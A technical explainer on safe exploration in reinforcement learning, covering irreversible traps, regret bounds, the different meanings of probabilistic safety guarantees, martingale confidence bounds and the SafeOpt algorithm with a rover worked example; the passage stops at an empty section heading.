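# Safe exploration algorithms with probabilistic guarantees against catastrophic actions

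## Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

Safe exploration is a field within reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system (an "agent") learns by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which ones are good, but some of them may do damage that nobody can repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that good driving cannot make up for an earlier crash, and uses the word "catastrophe" for any error that later actions cannot make up for.

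Safe exploration algorithms aim to keep the probability of a catastrophe, or the total harm from catastrophic errors, below a stated limit while the agent learns. Some have a mathematical proof that the limit holds. These include algorithms that estimate danger with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) or use Lyapunov functions (a tool from control theory for proving that a system stays within a region), Bayesian agents that plan for the worst case they find plausible, and agents that can ask a person for help. All of these need some knowledge that the agent does not collect through its own trials, because guaranteeing the limit is impossible without it.

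### States, rewards and regret

Papers on safe exploration often use a Mars rover as an example. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) included experiments on Martian terrain, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used as its model the Mars Science Laboratory, which can travel 20 metres before an operator on Earth can send it new instructions. In a much simpler example, a rover is either on firm ground or stuck in sand. Each day it can turn west or east. Turning west keeps it on firm ground and earns one unit of data. Turning east takes it into the sand, where it earns nothing and no action can ever get it out.

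Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has five parts: a set of states (firm ground, sand), a set of actions (west, east), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there. With γ = 0.99, turning west forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and a reward 69 days away counts about half as much as one today.

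An agent's learning is usually measured by its regret, the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Below, the reference policy is the best possible policy for the true environment, unless a source compares the agent with somebody else. Some regret is unavoidable because a learner makes mistakes, so theorists ask that regret be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A rover that wastes its first 50 days and then drives perfectly has a regret of 50, which is 5% of what it could have earned after 1,000 days and 0.05% after 100,000. A rover that turns east on the first day has a regret of T after T days, so its average loss never falls.

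The sand is a trap, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state that forces linear regret once the agent has reached it. The agent can never regain the long-run reward it could have had. Kosoy makes this exact by rescaling values to lie between 0 and 1 and letting the discount factor γ approach 1, so that the agent plans further ahead. If the rover takes a ten-day detour without reward, it loses about 0.096 of its value at γ = 0.99, about 0.001 at γ = 0.9999, and nothing in the limit. If it turns east, it loses the full value at every discount factor. An action is safe in a given state if it loses nothing in the limit.

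An agent can get trapped in a place that doesn't look dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* includes one comparison method that kept a rover off steep slopes but ignored whether it could get back. The researchers expected that the rover would never attempt a steep slope but could still end up somewhere with no safe way out.

In a multichain MDP, some choices can permanently cut the agent off from other states. Much of reinforcement learning theory instead deals with "ergodic" or "communicating" MDPs, in which a suitable policy leads from any state to any other.

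### Two environments and one first move

Now suppose the rover does not know which direction is safe. Kosoy illustrates the problem with two environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while action b leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. The other environment is the same, but with a and b swapped.

Two environments differ only in which of two actions, a or b, is fatal, and taking the fatal action loses one unit of reward on every step. Before its first action, the agent has no information that distinguishes the environments, so any algorithm takes b first with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret over T steps is at least pT where b is fatal and at least (1 − p)T where a is fatal. These bounds add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. An algorithm that always starts with a can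 avoid regret where b is fatal but has the maximum regret where a is fatal, while one that chooses its first action by a coin toss has linear expected regret in both environments.

More data or computing power would not help. The agent learns everything about its environment from a single step, but that step may already have been catastrophic. Adding a third action that is known to be harmless and gives a reward of, say, 0.5 per step would not help much either. An agent that always takes this action is perfectly safe but has a regret of T/2 in both environments. Even with this action available, no agent can guarantee both safety and a reward close to the best available.

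Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their version, the agent chooses once, and one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. In Kosoy's version, the agent faces the choice again on every step until it takes the fatal action, but the argument is the same. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the agent can consult. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1. The earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* uses the same pair of worlds, also with a heaven and a hell, to prove that no single policy can come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

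### How the standard theory gets round this

Most theorems about regret assume that no mistake is permanent. A common form of this assumption is the periodic reset, in which time is divided into episodes and the agent returns to its starting state after each one. If the rover went back to firm ground every 30 days, it would lose at most 30 days of data to a wrong turn, and it would avoid that turn afterwards. This assumption fits video games and simulators reasonably well. Kosoy objects that it means accepting numerous fatal mistakes during training, which is unacceptable with a spaceship or a surgical patient. Training in simulation first is at best a partial solution, because a simulation omits some details of the physical world, and those details may include a trap.

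Other theorems assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can recover from every error. An algorithm can then favour rarely visited states, since it can always come back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* rejects this assumption for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. It instead restricts the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. Finding the best exploration policy under that constraint is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems efficiently in general), so the paper uses a smaller set of safe policies, which may give a suboptimal result.

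Some false assumptions do more harm than others. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) compares the assumption that all errors are recoverable with the assumption that measurement noise follows a Gaussian bell curve. Real noise never quite does, but algorithms that assume it usually lose only a little accuracy. An algorithm that assumes all errors are recoverable ignores the kind of event that would destroy it.

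The least obvious way around the problem is to measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached. The agent is then compared with the best policy starting from that state, rather than from the beginning. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that enters Hell then counts as a success, because all actions there are equally worthless and every later step is therefore "optimal". Some versions of episodic regret have the same defect, because they measure regret in each episode given whatever happened in earlier ones. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to do well by this standard across sufficiently broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

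### Asymptotic optimality leads to the same place

Cohen and colleagues proved that, in a general setting, even a modest goal of this kind is not harmless. The agent has no need to rush, since it only has to do as well as possible from its current situation, but it still cannot achieve this by learning slowly and carefully.

The environments here need not be MDPs. The agent's observations and rewards may depend on its entire history, and the only restriction is that a computer program could calculate their probabilities to any precision. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero.

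The theorem for the strong version has two conditions besides strong asymptotic optimality. The first, the "No Heaven Assumption", is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach its maximum, so the agent cannot expect near-perfect reward forever. The second concerns an event E, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause E with probability at least ε > 0. Under the No Heaven Assumption, any such event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. An agent that keeps having ways to destroy itself will therefore eventually do so unless it loses the ability, a loss that Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitation".

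The core of the proof is the Try Everything Lemma, which says that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent carries out some plan only 19 times in such a situation. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the plan has been completed a 20th time, and that gives the maximum reward forever after. Because the agent never makes the 20th attempt, its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, completing the plan once more would have the highest possible value, but the agent's actual value stays below that because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, and since the second environment is computable, the agent is not asymptotically optimal. For plans of several steps, the proof proceeds by induction on their length.

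If each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the survival probabilities multiply, so the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01 and 500 attempts, this bound is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as n grows. The weak version of the theorem is nearly the same, except that the dangerous opportunity must come up in a fixed positive share of all time steps, not just infinitely often.

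Agents built for sublinear regret in recoverable MDPs were already well known to fall into traps where traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal, so it is more surprising that agents that meet it also fall into traps. Three existing asymptotically optimal designs (a Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq) satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

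The theorem has three limitations. It has no timescale, so an agent that runs for a year may never try the fatal plan. It also applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the 20th leap off a cliff leads to paradise, and few engineers would ask for that. In my reading, "incapacitated" is the weakest part because it need not be a harm, since destruction also becomes inaccessible if somebody permanently fences off the hazard.

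Cohen and colleagues concede that the word would not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They argue that a real-world agent that loses the ability to come to harm also loses much of its ordinary capacity. This is plausible in many cases, but it is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

In a small experiment on a 10 by 10 grid, some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps that took 30 units from the agent on every later step. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, left its exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the other agents and more than the mentor, and it handed over control on about 6.7% of steps. Its advantage over the other agents came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps.

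### What has to come from outside

Lack of prior knowledge leads to losses even when every error is recoverable. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses two nearly identical MDPs, each with two states and two actions, to show that an algorithm without prior knowledge must incur a start-up loss. The size of this loss depends on the "bias span", roughly a measure of how much a non-fatal error can lose. An algorithm that already knows a small enough limit on the bias span can rule out one of the two MDPs, so the argument no longer applies to it. When the environment contains traps, the same kind of ignorance leads to permanent loss, and again something other than the agent's own trials has to rule out the bad environment, or at least make it improbable.

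One source of such information is a prior, the probability that the agent assigns to each possible environment before seeing any data. The posterior is that probability updated on the data by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each environment's prior by the probability that environment gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they total 1. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a prior of 1/2 on "forever". If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0, it rules out a switch at any step up to 100, and its posterior for "forever" rises to 102/103, or about 99%.

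At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action early has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After the failure at step 100, another trial has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It gives up asymptotic optimality, because the action might have started yielding reward at step 101. Giving that up seems sensible for an agent in a dangerous environment.

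A prior does not refute the two-environment argument, however. A rover with a prior of 0.99 on "west is safe" will turn west, and it still loses everything if it is in the other environment. A prior can also have bad weights even if it covers every possibility. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) starts from an agent that acts optimally under a prior covering all computable environments. It then constructs another prior, with the same coverage, that puts nearly all its weight on a world where this agent's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Under the second prior, the agent's expected reward is close to zero, while other policies get almost the maximum.

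The rover can also use smoothness to learn something about ground it has never touched. The Lipschitz constant of a function is an upper limit on how fast the function can change as its input changes. If the probability of getting stuck has a Lipschitz constant of 0.005 per metre and is 1% at the rover's present position, it is at most 3% four metres away. The rover still needs to start from a place already known to be safe, because a Lipschitz constant limits only the differences between places.

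Finally, the information can come from a helper. In the two-environment problem, asking one question of someone who knows the safe direction reduces the regret to zero. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so it may be easier to keep a person in the loop. Kosoy's algorithm hands an action to an advisor when it cannot establish that the action is safe. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks a mentor in unfamiliar states and relies on a smoothness assumption elsewhere.

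The knowledge a helper needs depends on their role. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when an agent is about to carry it out, yet be very unlikely to stumble into it unaided, because it is complicated and unfamiliar. A person can therefore be a reliable guide for an agent to follow even if they cannot be relied on to stop it from acting dangerously.

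## What a probabilistic safety guarantee promises

A theorem can bound an agent's risk if the agent has a prior, a limit on how fast danger can change, or somebody to ask. In papers, the phrase "safe with high probability" often summarises such a theorem, but it has at least four different meanings, and an agent can satisfy one while violating another.

Suppose a rover runs for T steps. Let U_t be the event that it does something unsafe on step t, and c_t the cost of that step. Let S(T) be the probability that it completes all T steps without a catastrophe. Let ε and δ be small probabilities, and d a cost budget.

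| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safe at each step | P(U_t) ≤ ε for every t |
| Safe for the whole run | P(U_1 or U_2 or … or U_T) ≤ δ |
| Expected total cost within a budget | E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T] ≤ d |
| Vanishing excess risk over a mentor | S_mentor(T) − S_agent(T) → 0 as T grows |

### One step or the whole run

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses the per-step version of the guarantee to tune controllers with hundreds or thousands of parameters. Methods with stricter guarantees are too cautious to make progress at that scale, so each setting tried only has to be safe with at least a chosen probability.

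That requirement weakens quickly as the run gets longer. If every step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance of a run with no unsafe steps is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Over 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%, and the rover would take ten unsafe steps on average. For a 99% chance of completing a run of that length with no unsafe steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

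If the steps are not independent, we can infer even less about the whole run from a per-step guarantee. Suppose a single random event at the start makes either every step safe or every step unsafe. A per-step risk of 0.1% is then also the risk for the whole run. But if exactly one step in a 1,000-step run is unsafe, chosen at random, the per-step risk is still 0.1% and every run contains an unsafe step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each step's risk as the probability of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The per-step survival probabilities can then be multiplied using the chain rule of probability, without assuming independence.

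A whole-run guarantee limits the risk of each step to δ, but no lower. A rover that takes a 1% risk on its first step and none afterwards satisfies a whole-run limit of δ = 1% but violates a per-step limit of ε = 0.1%.

The same algorithm can have one kind of guarantee in theory and another in practice. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their method for tuning a drone's controller tries only safe settings over the whole run. The theorem's safety margin can be too cautious for experiments, so they also suggest a constant margin, which roughly limits the probability of failure in each iteration rather than over the whole run. Their drone experiments used a constant margin of two standard deviations. On a bell curve, the true value falls at least that far below its estimate about 2.3% of the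 time. If all 30 settings in one experiment had been at the edge of this margin, with independent errors, the chance that all were safe would have been about 50%. Settings further from the edge carry less risk, and none of the 30 was in fact unsafe.

### Budgets

A constrained MDP adds a separate cost to an ordinary MDP and usually limits the expected total of that cost. Suppose a rover may scrape at most one rock per run on average. A rover that scrapes exactly one rock on every run meets this limit, although it never has a clean run. A rover that scrapes 100 rocks on one run in 100 and none on the others also meets the limit, and it is safe for the whole run with δ = 1%. If it scraped 10,000 rocks on its bad run, it would still satisfy δ = 1%, but its average would be 100 times the limit.

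A small enough budget does imply a whole-run guarantee. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. A low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number, however. The rover with one bad run in 100 has a 0.01 probability of any scrape, but its expected number of scrapes is 1. For a catastrophe that ends the run, the two quantities are equal because it can happen at most once.

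Discounting can undermine this. If a rover is certain to destroy itself on step 1,000 and γ = 0.99, its expected discounted cost is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, which is within almost any budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate how much protection is lost. They allow each step an equal share of δ, which guarantees whole-run safety without discounting. For a run of 500 steps with γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, their formula guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most about 30%. A tighter budget would restore the 1% limit. They still used the discounted version to train a humanoid robot and a drone, partly because directly constraining the whole run tended to stall learning.

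A stricter type of budget applies to every run rather than to the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes such a constraint, which requires the total cost to stay below its limit with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a rule for each step by tracking how much of the budget remains. For example, a rover that may scrape ten rocks and has scraped seven may scrape at most three more.

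It also matters when the guarantee starts. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after the policy has converged. Algorithms with cumulative budgets are usually of the second type. A physical rover trained with one of these could crash before the guarantee takes effect.

### Comparison with a mentor

The fourth type of guarantee compares the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe with a mentor's. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run and the agent has 59.9%, the excess risk is only 0.1 percentage points, but the agent still causes a catastrophe in about 40% of runs. Plaut and colleagues accept that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor is nearly certain to fail. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person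 exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

Conversely, an agent with a constant 1% risk for the whole run satisfies δ = 1%, but it fails the comparison with a perfectly safe mentor because its excess risk never shrinks.

The total excess risk has to shrink as runs get longer, not just the average per step. Theorists call this stronger property subconstant regret. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's risk per step is 1/√T in a run of T steps. That risk is 1% in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% in a run of a million, so the average approaches zero. But the agent's chance of surviving the whole run also approaches zero, and is already below 10^−43 at 10,000 steps.

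### Adding up the risk over time

Most safe exploration algorithms estimate danger from data and act only where the estimate, plus a margin for error, stays within a safety limit. A guarantee for the whole run requires the margins to cover the estimation error at every step simultaneously.

The simplest way to achieve this is a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. If the run has a known length T, each step can have an error probability of δ/T. If the length is unknown, step t can have 6δ/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all positive integers t is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ over an infinite run.

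With δ = 5%, the first step gets about 3%, the tenth about 0.03% and the ten-thousandth about 3 in 10 billion. The margins grow much more slowly than these probabilities shrink. For a bell-shaped error, the margin is about 1.9 standard deviations on the first step and 6.2 on the ten-thousandth. Wei and colleagues' bound on total safety violations contains the same factor, T²π²/(6δ), multiplied by the number of candidate settings because any of them could be misjudged.

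Mestres and colleagues use a union bound over updates to a policy. If each update fails with probability at most δ̄, all K updates succeed with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ̄ must be 0.00005. The number of trial runs needed to estimate the constraint depends on log(4/δ̄), so each update needs only about 2.6 times as many runs as it would for 95% confidence in a single update.

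Their guarantee covers the policies, however, not the trial runs that produce the data. If every policy crashes in at most 1% of runs and each of 1,000 updates uses 1,000 runs, training may still involve up to 10,000 crashes. They trained in simulation, where crashes do no harm.

The second way to get a whole-run guarantee is to use a martingale inequality. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) describes this as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The best-known example is Ville's inequality of 1939, which is closely related to Doob's maximal inequality. Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

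If a gambler starts with one unit of money, never borrows and takes only fair or unfavourable bets, the gambler's wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. This means that it never falls below zero and its expected next value is never higher than its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 1/δ. Stopping cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability p, those cases contribute at least p/δ to the expected wealth. Therefore p/δ ≤ 1, so p ≤ δ. With δ = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts.

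An engineer can use this betting test to check whether a rover's wheels slip on less than 10% of attempts to cross gravel. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the opposite claim, that they slip on 10% or more. Each crossing without a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and each slip multiplies it by 0.1. The bet is fair if the slip rate is exactly 10%, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and unfavourable if the rate is higher. After 32 straight crossings without a slip, the wealth exceeds 20 and the engineer can reject the claim. The engineer can check the wealth after every crossing and stop at any point, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim is still at most 5%.

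The same argument works for every possible slip rate, with a separate gambler betting against each one. The engineer discards a rate if the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 1/δ. Because the bets against the true rate are fair, it survives the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it survives, a rover that crosses only when all the surviving rates are acceptable never crosses where the true rate is unacceptable. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) notes that most, if not all, methods for constructing such sequences of estimates rely on Ville's inequality. It directly bounds the probability of an error at any step of the run, whereas a union bound counts the errors on neighbouring steps separately even though their estimates share nearly all their data.

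### Random noise or random worlds

The number δ also depends on what is random. In the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the unknown function is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. An adversary could even choose the function, provided it satisfies a limit on how irregular it is. Wei and colleagues instead assume that the function is itself a random draw from a Gaussian process. The two kinds of guarantee are:

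- Noise only: P(failure in world w) ≤ δ for every world w in the permitted class.
- Noise and prior: the average of P(failure in world w), weighted by the prior probability of each w, is at most δ.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds with equal prior probability. An agent that is safe in 990 of them and certain to fail in the other ten meets the second guarantee with δ = 1%. If the rover is in one of those ten worlds, it will fail however many times the mission is repeated there. The first guarantee would require the agent to be safe with at least 99% probability in each of the 1,000 worlds.

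The second guarantee does limit the probability of failure in an individual world, but the limit depends on that world's prior probability. If the true world has a prior probability of 50%, an average failure probability of 1% means that the probability of failure there is at most 2%. If the true world has a prior probability of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 1,000%, so the guarantee sets no limit there. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the designers considered the true world very unlikely. A noise-only guarantee does not depend on prior probabilities, but it too covers only worlds in the permitted class.

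### Why a small δ is not a small risk

All these theorems have the form "if the assumptions hold, the probability of failure is at most δ". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to get from such a conditional probability to an estimate of the actual risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

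In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. The assumed chance of a flaw may even be optimistic, since they cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

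Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculations. For a rover, the theory might be that the next state depends only on the current state and action, the model might include a particular Lipschitz constant, and the calculations would include the software. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in the theory, 95% confident in the model if the theory is right, and 99.5% confident in the software. The probability that all three are right is about 93.6%, which leaves a 6.4% chance of a flaw. If a flaw would lead to a catastrophe one time in five, the total risk is about 1.3%, even if the theorem has a δ of one in a million. Reducing δ to one in a billion would barely change that total, but raising confidence in the model from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 0.5%.

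The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the theorem provides no way to estimate it. A false assumption need not lead to harm. In robot experiments by Mestres and colleagues, the number of trial runs and the size of the updates did not meet the theorems' conditions, yet the robots were safer than the theoretical bounds required.

Ord and colleagues argue that when δ is already extremely low, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than δ than lower, because almost any other value would be higher. They also argue that the problem is not hopeless, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Adding a second, independent argument for safety makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. If each has a 6.4% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.4%. The safety proofs of two algorithms are not independent in this sense if they rely on the same Lipschitz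 constant, because one wrong number can invalidate both.

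## Safe optimisation with Gaussian processes

Safe optimisation is a simpler problem than exploring an MDP, because no state carries over from one trial to the next. An engineer has a finite list of settings, for example the possible gains of a drone's controller. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), which a test measures with noise. The engineer wants the setting with the highest value but must never test one whose value is below a threshold h. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this problem and SafeOpt, an algorithm that solves it with a whole-run guarantee.

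One of their applications was therapy for spinal cord injuries, in which doctors choose stimulation patterns for implanted electrodes. Some patterns cause pain or harm. Other treatments carry a worse risk, because slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure (*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*). Patients also differ in sensitivity, so a limit that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

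Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses a probability model of f to choose each test, but it does not account for whether the test is safe. A well-known version called GP-UCB always tests the setting with the highest plausible value. The model often has little data about that setting, so its true value may be far below the safety threshold.

SafeOpt needs a seed set of settings the engineer knows to be safe before testing starts. It also needs the assumption that similar settings have similar values.

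### Predicting values that nobody has measured

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint bell-shaped distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), which determines how much a measurement at one input reveals about the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = κ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

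Here κ is the typical size of the function's values, and the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which those values stay similar.

Suppose the engineer has made t tests, with noise of standard deviation σ. Let y_t be the list of measurements, K_t the matrix of covariances between the tested inputs, and k_t(x) the list of covariances between x and each tested input. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at x is a bell curve with this mean and variance:

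μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

s_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls as the engineer tests inputs correlated with x. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on which inputs the engineer tested but not on the results.

For example, take κ = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and suppose a single test gives a measurement of 1. At the tested input, the prediction is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The prediction is below 1 because the model attributes part of the measurement to noise. One length-scale away, the prediction is 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.84. Three length-scales away, it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as before the test.

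### A margin that holds everywhere at once

SafeOpt turns each prediction into a confidence interval, which is the mean plus or minus a multiple b_t of the standard deviation:

μ_{t−1}(x) ± b_t s_{t−1}(x)

A setting whose lower bound is above the threshold is safe if its interval contains the true value. With a multiplier of 2, the true value at any one setting has a 2.3% chance of being below the lower bound. Among 10,000 settings, this would happen at about 230 on average. The algorithm searches the whole list for settings that look safe, so it can easily pick one where the model is too optimistic. The intervals therefore have to contain the true values at all settings simultaneously.

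A guarantee that covers the whole run requires the confidence bounds to hold at every step. A single false lower bound could lead the algorithm to wrongly classify a whole neighbourhood as safe.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use a multiplier that meets both requirements when the unknown functions are random draws from a Gaussian process:

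b_t = √(2 log(2|D|π²t² / (6δ)))

|D| is the number of settings. The formula comes from a union bound over all settings and all steps, and it covers a reward function and a safety function together. With 10,000 settings and δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 5.2 on the first test and 6.4 on the thirtieth.

This guarantee averages over random worlds. For a guarantee that holds for every function in a permitted class, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a different multiplier, which for a single function is

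b_n = B + 4σ √(γ_{n−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))

B is the RKHS norm bound, an assumed limit on how irregular the function is relative to the kernel (the next section discusses how to choose it). The information capacity γ_{n−1} is the most information that n − 1 measurements could give about the function. The number of settings does not appear in the formula. For many common kernels, γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, because later measurements partly repeat the information from earlier ones nearby.

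The constants in such formulas matter a great deal. In the original SafeOpt theorem, the multiplier is √(2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ)). With κ = 1, σ = 0.4, B = 1 and δ = 5%, it comes to about 89 standard deviations on the first test, compared with 4.2 for the later formula, and few settings would ever look safe with such a wide margin.

### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, so the values of two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. Before the first test, the seeds have a lower bound of h and the other settings have no bounds at all. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

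1. Update the lower bound l_t(x) and upper bound u_t(x) of every setting. Each new interval is intersected with the earlier ones, so lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise.
2. Compute the safe set S_t. A setting x′ belongs to it if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Find the potential maximisers, which are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other safe setting is certainly not the best.
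4. Find the potential expanders. A safe setting x is an expander if u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set. If its value turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the safe set would grow.
5. Test the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

The engineer can stop once none of these intervals is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The algorithm then recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

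Testing expanders can lead to better settings, even though many expanders have poor values themselves. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions with 100 random safe seeds for each. Both algorithms rarely tested an unsafe setting, but SafeOpt found better settings on average. Safe-UCB sometimes did not test a setting at the edge of the safe set whose value was just above the threshold, so it never found the better settings beyond it.

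### A worked example

A rover's drive motor has a dial that runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the engineer knows that setting 1.0 is safe.

After a few tests, the interval at 1.0 is 0.6 to 0.7. The value cannot fall from 0.6 to 0 over a distance shorter than 0.6/2 = 0.3, so every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. More tests at 1.0 would not extend this range. Even if the value there were 0.7, it would guarantee safety only within a distance of 0.35, and the nearest settings outside the safe set are 0.4 away.

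The interval at 1.3 is much wider, from −0.2 to 1.2. Its lower bound is below the threshold, but the setting is still safe because of the algorithm's information about 1.0. It is also a potential expander, because a value of 1.2 would extend the safe set by another 0.6. If no other candidate has a wider interval, the algorithm tests 1.3 next.

Suppose after several tests the interval at 1.3 has narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.55. The lower bound of 0.4 makes settings up to 0.2 above 1.3 safe, so the safe set now reaches 1.5. Setting 1.3 is no longer a potential maximiser, because its upper bound of 0.55 is below the 0.6 guaranteed at 1.0. It is no longer an expander either, because even a value of 0.55 would extend the safe set only to 1.575, short of the next setting at 1.6. The algorithm moves on to settings such as 1.5.

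If the interval at 1.3 had instead narrowed to between 0.15 and 0.19, the safe set could not have grown on that side. Even a value of 0.19 covers a distance of only 0.095, less than one step of the dial. The algorithm would never test 1.4 or anything above it, even if all those settings were safe.

### The theorem

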